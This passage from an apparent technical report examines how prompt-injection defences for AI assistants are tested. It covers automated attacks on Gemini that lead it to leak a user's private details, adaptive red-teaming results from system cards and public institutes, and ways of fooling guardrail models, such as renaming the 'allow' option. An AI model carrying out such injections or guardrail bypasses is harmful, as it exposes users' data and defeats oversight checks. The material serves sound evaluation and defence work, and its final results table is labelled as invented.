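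Such an attacker would not need to break the rules. If the user has asked the assistant to pay a bill, the rules have to allow a payment, and the attacker can try to change the amount or the recipient. CaMeL and ROPE address this by tracking the source of each detail, but they depend on the sources being labelled correctly. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, a system that trusts the whole request will treat the stranger's instructions as the user's own. Rules about actions also don't prevent false answers, because the assistant can give them without using tools.

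## What developers and public institutes report about deployed models

Companies that sell language models also attack them before release and publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. These results cover current commercial models, whereas several of the academic tests used small open ones. A commercial assistant usually has several layers of protection, and a company can test it with all, some or none of them switched on. Readers therefore need to know which layers were on and whether the attacker had prepared for them.

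### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full threat model for its tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini models. In its scenarios, a conversation contains a private detail, such as the user's passport number, and the user then asks for a summary of an email or calendar event that the attacker wrote. The attacker wants the assistant to pass on the detail. The attacker may know what the user will ask, but does not know the detail or the rest of the conversation.

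The attacker can query the model as often as they like while preparing the injection. Some attackers see only its replies, and others also see its output probabilities. One injection has to work on many users, so Shi and colleagues tuned each injection on one set of invented conversations and measured its success on 500 others. They assumed the assistant always reads the planted text.

The evaluation of Gemini 2.0 used three automated attacks. In Actor-Critic, one language model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the target's output probabilities. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the attacker's intended action more probable. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only the target's replies, and keeps the injections whose replies come closest to the intended action. When Gemini 2.0 had no defence, at least one of the three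 attacks succeeded in more than 70% of conversations in every scenario, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to make.

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences in the calendar scenario. For the non-adaptive test, they tuned injections on the undefended model and tried them on the defended one. For the adaptive test, they ran the attacks with the defence in place. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks.

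| Defence | How it works | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Describes injections to the model and gives examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the untrusted text, not to expose private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
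| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack has taken place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Has another model check whether the reply obeys the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Has another model check whether the reply fits the user's request, without seeing the untrusted text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

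The adaptive attacks raised the highest success rate against six of the eight defences but did worse than the non-adaptive attacks against the other two. The difference was large for the retrieved data classifier. Injections tuned with no defence in place got past it 68.2% of the time, and an attacker who knew about the defence could use those too. A company that tested it only with adaptive attacks would have badly overrated it, ranking it among the three best defences. Shi and colleagues suspect that something like gradient masking explains the difference.

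The user instruction classifier did best, and the Warning came second. Shi and colleagues caution that both probably suit this simple setting, where the attacker needs only one extra action from the assistant, and may do worse against attacks that need several actions. The Warning also interferes when a user wants to send a private detail to someone they trust.

### Training Gemini on the attacks

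Shi and colleagues used the same attacks to produce training data for Gemini 2.5. They generated thousands of successful injections and paired each with a reply that ignored it and did what the user had asked. To get these replies, they ran the model with the Warning in place and used the user instruction classifier to remove any that still followed the injection. They trained the model on the email tools but not the calendar tools, so that they could test whether the training also worked for tools it had not covered.

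Shi and colleagues found that attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often when they tuned the injections against that model than when they reused injections tuned against Gemini 2.0. The reused injections, in a set of 1,799 prompts, succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
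| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that training reduced the attack success rate by an average of about 47% (percentage points, according to the table). Much of that reduction comes from Beam Search, and an attacker who found that Beam Search no longer worked would switch to TAP. Against the best of the three attacks, the rate fell by 46 points in the email scenario but only about 5 in the calendar scenario, whose tools the model had not trained on. The same attack algorithms had also produced the training data, so an unfamiliar method might succeed more often.

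Adding the Warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, which had not had the training, the Warning alone cut the rate to 10.8%, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the Warning. Shi and colleagues ran all these tests on the model without the other guardrails in Google's products, so the figures are not the rates Gemini's users face.

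They had been running such attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that more capable models were not automatically more robust. Some were easier to attack because they followed instructions better.

### Known attacks on new models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares the model with competing models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, they succeeded 3.1% of the time against Sol, more often than with 15 attempts against Opus 5.

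The attacks came from a contest that the security company Gray Swan organised with several developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Contestants attacked a range of models in 28 scenarios. The benchmark is a static test because it reuses a fixed set of 1,130 contest attacks that transferred well from one model to another. The contest took place in the first quarter of 2026, months before Anthropic released Opus 5.

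Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards, but ran its rivals' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. Any effect on the comparison would have favoured the rivals. The card also includes results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warns that they are not directly comparable because that model was one of those the contestants targeted.

The 2.0% therefore measures how well attacks that had worked on other models carried over to Opus 5, not what a person could do after studying Opus 5.

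### From one attempt to fifteen

It is tempting to work out the risk from repeated attacks using the rate for one. If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 38\%.$$

Anthropic measured 20.0%. The same sum gives 3.0% for Opus 5, where the measured rate was 2.0%, and 7.2% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, where the measured rate was 5.5%.

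The calculation goes wrong because it treats all cases as equally vulnerable. Let $q_i$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in case $i$. The share of $n$ cases that fall within $k$ attempts is

$$P_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-q_i)^k\big].$$

When $q_i$ is high, the first few attempts usually succeed and later ones add nothing, and when $q_i$ is zero, no number of attempts helps. For a given one-attempt average, any variation in $q_i$ between cases therefore lowers $P_{15}$. Sol's successes must cluster in particular cases.

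The published success rates of 3.1% for one attempt and 20% for 15 are not enough to forecast the rate for 100 attempts, as two invented populations of cases show. Suppose each attempt has a 13.8% chance of success in 22.5% of cases and no chance in the rest. This matches both published rates, and the rate can never exceed 22.5%. Suppose instead that every attempt succeeds in 1.76% of cases and each attempt has a 1.36% chance of success in the others. This also matches both published rates, but the rate reaches 75% after 100 attempts.

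The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in an older Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5, an earlier model, 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Treating the attempts as independent would predict 38% within ten, which is fairly close, but 99% within 100, so the error can grow quickly with more attempts.

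### Anthropic's adaptive tests

Anthropic also warns against relying on fixed attacks, and its card for Opus 5 includes three tests that the company calls adaptive. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, where it reasons at length before acting.

| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, tuned on earlier models | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
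| Computer use | Shade, tuned on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browser | Professional human attackers | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0 of 129 scenarios |

The computer-use result is an extreme case of clustering. Shade succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in the same scenario. If each success had been equally likely to occur in any of the 14 scenarios, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. The success rate in the vulnerable scenario was about 7.5%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for a customer whose work resembles that scenario.

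In the coding test, Shade was trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it on the new ones. For Opus 5, this is closer to a transfer attack than to an attack tuned on the target. This also complicates the comparison with Opus 4.8, against which 7.03% of attempts succeeded. If Shade was trained against Opus 4.8, part of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 comes from Shade not having been trained against Opus 5.

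The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, which inspect the text a tool returns before the model acts on it. Anthropic describes how it tuned Shade to the scenarios, but doesn't say whether Shade had information about the probes or trained with them switched on. If neither was the case, the last column is a zero-knowledge test of the probes, even though the attack was adaptive in other ways.

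A lower success rate per attempt may also not stop an attacker who keeps trying. On Opus 4.8 in the computer-use test, the probes reduced successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%, but attackers succeeded in eight of the 14 scenarios with the probes and seven without. VentureBeat found a similar pattern in the February card for Opus 4.6. A single attempt on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

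The browser test received the most optimistic coverage. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zero in the last row. That is the result for auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently, since one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. But an attacker who knows about both can look for an injection that passes both, as Carlini and Wagner did with a classifier and its detector. The card does not establish that the human attackers knew about auto mode or had practised against it.

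The two columns leave out some customers. Claude Cowork, the product in the browser test, always runs the probes, so nobody uses it without safeguards. Some people use it with the probes but without auto mode. Anthropic left this setup out to compare the bare model with its safest configuration.

Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the exact deployment and risk being detected when they try repeatedly. Allowing 200 attempts is permissive, but it doesn't compensate for an attacker who may not have known about the safeguards. Earlier cards also included a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card came out.

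Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (October 2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models in resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of these tests left out the safeguards that customers get.

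### OpenAI's own attacker

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a language model it trained through self-play to find attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August update to the GPT-5.6 card gives Sol a failure rate of about 0.05% when the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages or other material the model reads succeeded 3.77% of the time.

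The 3.77% is close to the 3.1% that Anthropic reported for one attempt on Sol, but the two tests used different attacks and scenarios. They also rank the GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders of robustness. In OpenAI's test of hidden instructions, the smaller models did slightly better than Sol, with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On the Gray Swan attacks, Sol did best with 20.0% within 15 attempts, followed by Terra with 30.4% and Luna with 43.9%.

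Some of this difference may arise because one test counts one attempt and the other counts 15, and clustering can change how the models rank. The attackers also differ, and OpenAI updated its figures after Anthropic's card appeared. Separating these causes would require running one attacker on all three models with the same budget and safeguards.

### Tests by public institutes

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, measured how much more often attacks succeed against the same model when they are newly written for it. The target in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, was an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office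 and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The testers kept the practice tasks separate from the test tasks, so they can't have reached 81% just by fitting the attack to particular requests. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, which they had not been written for. An attacker may therefore need to know the model well but not the application around it.

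CAISI also repeated attacks with five aims, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have passed 90% after three, so here too some cases were much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each aim separately, since an average gives sending a harmless email the same weight as stealing files. It also advises evaluators to keep shared benchmarks up to date, write new attacks for each new model, and allow several attempts wherever a real attacker could make them.

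The companies' own adaptive results mostly lack this kind of outside check. Anthropic's card gives Shade's results only for Claude models, and OpenAI used GPT-Red on its own models. CAISI published its improvements to AgentDojo, so other testers can build on them, though its figures are for a model from 2024.

A larger contest came closer to testing many companies' models against the same adaptive attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts on 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks succeeded much more often against some models than others, and as with Gemini, the more capable models were not always more robust. Gray Swan ran the contest, and several companies whose models were tested helped to analyse the data, so it was not fully independent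 either.

Attacks often transferred from more robust models to weaker ones, but were much less likely to transfer in the other direction. This matters for Anthropic's comparison because its benchmark builds on this contest. If many of the benchmark's 1,130 attacks were developed against models weaker than Opus 5, they would tend to fail against Opus 5 even if attackers working directly on it could find others that succeed. The order of Opus 5 and Sol may well be right, but the tenfold gap between them depends partly on which models the contestants had been attacking.

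## Reporting results across several attacks and models

Shi and colleagues ran three attacks on each Gemini defence and reported the highest of the three success rates. Another tester might have reported the average instead. Both figures would be correct, but they could lead a reader to opposite conclusions about the defence.

### Three ways to combine attacks

Suppose a tester runs attacks A, B and C on four inputs, all of which the system handles correctly when nobody attacks it.

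| Attack | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fooled | Fooled | Correct | Correct | 50% |
| B | Correct | Fooled | Fooled | Correct | 50% |
| C | Correct | Correct | Correct | Fooled | 75% |

Let $s_i(a)$ be 1 if the system handles input $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. With $n$ inputs and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of $m$ attacks, the tester can report

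$$\text{average over attacks} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(a) = 58\%,$$

$$\text{best single attack} = \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(a) = 50\%,$$

$$\text{worst case per input} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}s_i(a) = 0\%.$$

The worst case per input is the robust accuracy defined at the start of the report. It is the accuracy against an attacker who has all three attacks and uses whichever works on each input. The 50% is the accuracy against an attacker who has to choose one attack and use it on every input, and the 58% is the accuracy against an attacker who picks an attack at random.

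Worst-case accuracy per input is never higher than accuracy under the strongest single attack, because an input counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Accuracy under the strongest single attack is never higher than the average accuracy across attacks.

The average also depends on which failed attacks the tester includes. Adding a fourth attack that never works raises it from 58% to 69%, although the system is no safer. The other two figures stay the same.

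A table that gives only the accuracy under each attack does not contain enough information to calculate the worst case per input, but it does set limits:

$$1-\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\big(1-\mathrm{RA}(a)\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{RA}(\mathcal{A})\;\le\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{RA}(a).$$

If a paper reports accuracies of 90%, 88% and 85% under three attacks, the attacks succeeded on 10%, 12% and 15% of the inputs. The worst-case accuracy, which counts only inputs that withstand all three attacks, is 63% if no two attacks succeeded on the same input, and 85% if the strongest attack succeeded on every input that the others did. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the strongest attack alone often comes very close to the worst case. They still want the worst case calculated per input, partly because it ends claims that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y.

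The worst case assumes that the attacker can find out which attack works, either by testing attacks on a copy of the system or by making several attempts. If the threat model allows one attempt and no practice, the best single attack is a fairer summary. For a randomised defence, taking the worst of ten runs treats ordinary bad luck as a successful attack, because a classifier that is right 90% of the time on an altered image has only a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row. The tester should instead run each finished attack against fresh random choices and report how often it succeeds.

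### DeepSec and its critique

DeepSec (Ling et al., 2019) is a software platform for comparing attacks and defences on image classifiers. Ling and colleagues rewrote many published methods to run on it and concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) argued that most of them offered no robustness against the best known attacks.

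Carlini's first objection was that DeepSec generated its adversarial images on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them. The DeepSec paper called this test "non-adaptive and white-box", while Carlini called it black-box and transfer-only. Both labels describe an attacker who has every parameter of the undefended model and none of the defended one. Carlini compared the test to trying to break one cipher with the exact pattern that breaks another.

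The second objection was to averaging accuracy across attacks. On CIFAR-10, the DeepSec paper highlighted NAT, a simple form of adversarial training, because it had the highest average. Carlini pointed out that stronger attacks had already shown NAT to be less robust than adversarial training with PGD on every measure of distance. DeepSec's designers had also trained their PGD version incorrectly, for 20 passes over the data instead of 83 and on a network that was too small.

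The average also combined different threat models. About half of the attacks limited the largest change to any pixel, 45% limited the overall distance, and 5% limited the number of changed pixels. The average therefore describes an attacker who randomly draws a threat model in those proportions and then an attack. Some of the defences were claimed to be robust under only one of these limits, so the designers were also penalising them for failing against attacks outside those claims.

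Another error came from calculating success rates over different numbers of images. The designers replayed against the PGD-trained model only the images that had fooled the undefended model. There were 134 of these for LLC, a one-step attack, and 1,000 for ILLC, a stronger version with many steps. LLC fooled the defended model on about 52 images (39%) and ILLC on 163 (16.3%), so LLC appeared more effective. If we count the 866 images on which LLC had already failed as failures, its success rate is about 5%, a third of ILLC's.

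In the online discussion *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the owner of the DeepSec code repository replied to Carlini on behalf of the project. The owner said the paper had stated at the start of its second section that the attacker did not know about the defences. The owner added that an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill and that nobody can prove a given one is the best.

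The second point is true, but it is a reason to try stronger attacks, since each one can only bring the upper bound closer to the truth. On the first point, Carlini accepted that readers learn something from a transfer test, and asked the designers to say "transfer-only" in the abstract and in each general conclusion. He reported that a speaker at another conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

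In *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), the owner defended the averages by arguing that no system is perfectly secure, but people still reasonably call Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, and an average captures this "statistical" security. Carlini agreed that some systems are more robust than others but said that worst-case accuracy already measures the difference. Under the strongest attacks then known, PGD training kept about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while PixelDefend kept 9%.

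The owner's idea could work if the weights matched how often users face each attack, as in the earlier example of a mixture of attackers. DeepSec's weights came from how many attacks of each type its designers chose to include, which is unrelated to how often users face them.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A shared set of well-tested attacks avoids some of these errors. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on the defended model and reports the worst case for each input. It needs no tuning because its settings are the same for every model and data set.

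Two of the four attacks are versions of AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The other uses a ratio of differences between logits. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the gradients of cross-entropy can vanish, but the ratio stays the same. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that causes a mistake, and has worked on some models with gradient masking. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

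Attacks with similar success rates may fool different inputs, so a worst-case evaluation benefits more from varied attacks than from a large number of them. For example, PGD is almost the same as one older method apart from its random first step, and Carlini and colleagues consider running both less useful than running one of them and a quite different attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard for image classifiers, which covered more than 120 models at the time of the paper. It had separate tasks for two kinds of distance limit and for common corruptions such as noise, so it avoided mixing threat models as DeepSec did. Croce and colleagues also released more than 80 of the models in a library so that other researchers can attack them directly. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely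 used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness.

Croce and colleagues report that, in a large comparison, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than almost all the published evaluations had. It is also a much better test than DeepSec's, because it attacks the defended model and uses that model's gradients. But AutoAttack is a static attack, even though it has full access to the model. The fixed settings that make its scores comparable also prevent it from adapting to new obstacles in a particular defence. A designer who checks each draft of a defence against AutoAttack may therefore end up with one that withstands AutoAttack but few other attacks.

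A good AutoAttack score shows only that a defence has passed the minimum test. The suite works best on adversarially trained classifiers, which are ordinary networks with usable gradients. If a defence uses a detector, randomness or input preprocessing, a low score is enough to show that it fails, but a high score should be followed by further tests. Pintor and colleagues found that AutoPGD failed on several newer models even with no limit on how much it could change the input.

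When designers compare a new defence with older ones, they should use the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each. If an older paper claimed 99% and a later attack reduced this to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say the comparison must use 80%.

### Results on several models

A defence can work on one model and fail on another. In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) studied guardrails for AI assistants. Each guardrail is a small model that reads a written security policy and an action the assistant proposes, then decides whether to allow the action. They measured the fail-open rate, the share of prohibited actions that the guardrail allows. When they tested attacks on the text, they counted only actions that the guardrail had correctly blocked before the attack.

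One defence hides most of the text from the guardrail, passing on only the fields that the policy mentions, such as a message's destination. It removes tool outputs, where the original attack had placed its text. An attacker who knows this can write a false description into one of the remaining fields. The action is still prohibited, so the guardrail should block it.

| Model | Original attack | Adapted attack, median policy | Adapted attack, worst policy |
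|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-EN | 0% | 87.4% | 100% |
| LAYA-ML | 0% | 16.2% | 55.7% |
| LAYA-TD | 0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| RLCD | 0% | 82.0% | 100% |
| VON | 0% | 57.0% | 100% |

The defence went from no failures to a 100% fail-open rate on four of the five models. This is a fair headline if readers also learn that it is the result for the worst of up to six policies for each model. The defence held on all five models when the policy prohibited irreversible actions that the user had not approved. It failed when the policy described permitted actions by a visible feature that an attacker could imitate, such as an internal address. Customers with only the first kind of policy would overestimate their risk if they relied on the 100% figure. An average would be too low for those with only the second kind.

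Averages over models can be just as misleading. In another attack, the attacker changes only the name of the option that means "allow", leaving its definition and the action unchanged. Azizi and colleagues searched 198 possible names and reached fail-open rates between 98% and 100% on four models, averaged over the policies. The rates for RLCD and VON stayed at their original 10% and 20%, because the software around these two models never passes them the name. The mean is 71% over all six models, far from the result for any single model, and 99.5% without the two immune ones.

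VON's immunity also applied only to this attack. When the attacker added six lines of irrelevant text to the tool output instead, VON allowed 41.1% of the actions it had previously blocked, compared with 24.2% for LAYA-EN. A paper should therefore report each model separately under each attack. If it also gives an average over models, it should give the range beside it and explain the weights.

Evaluators also have to state, for each result, whether the attacker optimised the attack on that model or transferred it from another. The five best names for LAYA-EN raised LAYA-TD's fail-open rate by 38.2 percentage points, exactly as much as LAYA-TD's own best names did. The LAYA-EN names raised the rate by 30.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, while names chosen for Qwen2.5-7B raised it by 95.3 points. On LAYA-ML, the LAYA-EN names lowered the rate slightly. A reader who had only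 the transferred results could not tell whether a model resisted the attack in general or only resisted names chosen for another model.

The same distinction applies when a tester adds a defence to one model. Azizi and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to judge by the definitions and ignore the options' names, which cut the fail-open rate for the name that had worked best from 100% to 4%. They then searched the same 198 names again with the instruction in place and found others that brought the fail-open rate back to 100% on all six policies. The 4% comes from reusing an attack chosen before the instruction was added, so it belongs in the zero-knowledge column.

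### The cost to normal use

When Azizi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B to screen messages for prompt injections, it let through only 0.7% of the attacks but also blocked every harmless message. Testers should use the same version and settings of a defence to measure both how many attacks it lets through and how many harmless messages it blocks.

Even with both figures, it can be hard to tell whether a defence helps or just makes the system more cautious. Azizi and colleagues therefore compared each defence with an undefended guardrail that blocks the same share of permitted actions. If a defence blocks 30% of them, they lower the undefended guardrail's blocking threshold until it also blocks 30%, then attack both. The defence is an improvement only if it has the lower fail-open rate.

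One comparison covered four defences on three models and six policies. Of the 72 results, the defences won 45, tied 21 and lost six. The defence that hides most of the text won 16 of its 18 and tied the other two, but it blocked 68.7% of permitted actions under the policy against irreversible actions. The attacks did not target the defences, so a win does not show that a defence is worth its drawbacks against an adaptive attacker. To find that out, a company would have to repeat the comparison with attacks adapted to the defences.

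Defences make image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. RobustBench includes only robust models, so its leaderboard doesn't show how an ordinary model would have scored. *VanillaBench* adds these baselines. It finds that recent robust models have come closer to ordinary ones but are still substantially less accurate, especially on harder data sets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Researchers disagree about whether better training could remove this gap or some of it is unavoidable.

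### Sampling error, seeds and budgets

A success rate from a few hundred cases is an estimate, and small differences between estimates may be due to chance. If an attack succeeds in none of $n$ independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. Anthropic's result of no successes in 129 browser scenarios is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, for the same attackers and similar scenarios. This range covers only the choice of scenarios. It makes no allowance for a better attacker.

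Azizi and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping. They drew $n$ items at random from a set of $n$, allowing repeats, and recalculated the success rate. They did this 4,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each draw kept an item's results before and after the attack together, because the first result determines whether the second one counts. In one test, adding a polite closing to 88 messages that a guardrail had correctly blocked got 88.6% of them through, with an interval from 81.4% to 94.8%.

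If attempts on the same case tend to succeed or fail together, the bootstrap has to resample whole cases rather than single attempts. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, the attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval from about 0.3% to 0.9%. Resampling scenarios gives 0% to 1.6%, with a lower bound of 0% because more than a third of the resamples leave out the vulnerable scenario.

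Percentages can also hide how few cases they are based on. On a policy against sending passwords, the success rates of five text attacks on LAYA-ML were all 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, which suggests that it had correctly blocked only about three of the prohibited actions before the attacks. Three successes out of three is a rate of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval starts at 29%. Papers should give the number of cases next to each rate.

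Many attacks use random numbers, so running the same code with a different random seed can change the result. Carlini ran one of DeepSec's simplest attacks 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. With that much variation, two runs of the same attack will differ by more than 19 points about one time in 20. The DeepSec paper reported one figure for each attack and no measure of spread, so many of the differences in its tables could be due to chance.

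A tester who repeats an attack with different random seeds can report the mean and spread of its success rate, or report the worst case, which counts the attack as successful on an input if any run fooled the model. The mean describes an attacker who runs the attack once, and the worst case describes one who makes all the runs, so the choice should follow the declared budget. Comparing one defence's mean with another's worst case would be misleading. Training the defended model also involves chance, and repeating the attack on one trained copy does not measure this variation.

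For a defence that slows an attacker down, a curve of success rate against number of attempts is more informative than a single success rate. Trying ten names at random against Qwen2.5-7B raised the fail-open rate to 88% on average without the instruction to ignore the options' names, and to 41% with it. Trying all 198 names raised it to 100% in both cases. The instruction doesn't stop an attacker who can make 198 attempts, but it might help if each attempt risked detection.

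For images, the budget is usually a limit on the size of the change. If an attack looks for the smallest change that works, the tester can run it once per image, sort the distances, and count the images that fall within each limit. An attack that works within a fixed limit has to run several times, and Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on each image to find the smallest limit at which it succeeds. If the curves for two defences cross, neither is better overall, and researchers who report only one limit may have chosen the one that suits their own defence.

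### When a language model counts the successes

Attacks on language models often have no simple test of success, so testers ask another language model to judge each reply. Suppose this judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures as successes. If the true success rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$\hat p = t\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\hat p-f}{t-f}.$$

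With $t=90\%$ and $f=2\%$, a measured rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 3.4%, and a measured rate of 2% corresponds to no real successes. With the same judge, a true rate of 80% gives a measured rate of 72.4%. The judge's errors therefore make weak defences look stronger and strong defences look weaker, which narrows the measured gap between them.

A judge's overall accuracy is not enough to make this correction. Geng and colleagues found 98 of 100 judgements correct in *PIArena*, which is reassuring for attacks that succeed half the time. But if an attack succeeds in 2% of cases, a judge that always answers "failure" is also 98% accurate. People need to check samples of both apparent successes and apparent failures for each defence, because a defence may change the style of the replies and therefore the mistakes the judge makes.

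Taking the worst case over many attacks makes false successes more serious. If each of ten attacks has an independent 2% chance of a false success on an input, the defence will appear to fail on about 18% of inputs even if every attack failed. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successes by hand. When there are too many for that, a person can check the apparent successes on each input one at a time and stop at the first real one. Where possible, evaluators should use ordinary code to determine whether an attack succeeded, for instance by checking whether a file reached the attacker's address.

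### A sample table

The table below gives invented test results for the fictional email assistant whose makers claimed that at most 5% of attacks succeed. The company sells the assistant with two underlying models, P and Q, and tested both on the same 200 cases. Each figure is an attack success rate, so lower is better.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Zero-knowledge | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
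| **P** | **Worst case per input** | **90%** | **16%** (12–22%) | **48%** (41–55%) |
| P | Published template | 25% | 2% | – |
| P | Automated search, optimised on P | 75% | 9% | 31% |
| P | Human testers | 80% | 11% | 35% |
| **Q** | **Worst case per input** | **62%** | **6%** (3–10%) | **21%** (16–27%) |
| Q | Published template | 4% | 0% | – |
| Q | Automated search, transferred from P | 30% | 1.5% | 5% |
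| Q | Automated search, optimised on Q | 42% | 3% | 10% |
| Q | Human testers | 48% | 4% | 15% |

For the zero-knowledge column, the testers prepared each attack on the undefended assistant and then used it on the defended one. For the adaptive column, they had the filter's code and parameters and up to 100 practice emails per case. The transferred search used its practice emails on P. The worst case in the adaptive column also counts the zero-knowledge successes. The ranges are 95% intervals over the 200 cases.

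The notes under such a table should give the settings of each attack, the number of runs and the method of counting successes. In this test, each attack ran once and code checked whether the file had arrived. The notes should also report how the defence affected legitimate use. The filter altered 0.8% of legitimate emails. With the defence, the assistant completed 96% of the tasks it could do without it on P, and 97% on Q. All these figures were within the limits the company had declared. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different attacks, each carefully adapted to the defence, to a very long table of similar, unadapted attacks.

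The company's claim is false for both models. The defence still removes much of the risk, lowering the worst case from 90% to 48% on P and from 62% to 21% on Q. But if the company had tested Q only with attacks transferred from P, it would have measured exactly 5% and announced that its claim was correct. Averaging the seven results for Q with the defence in place would have given 5.5%, and adding one more published template that never worked would have lowered that average to 4.8%.
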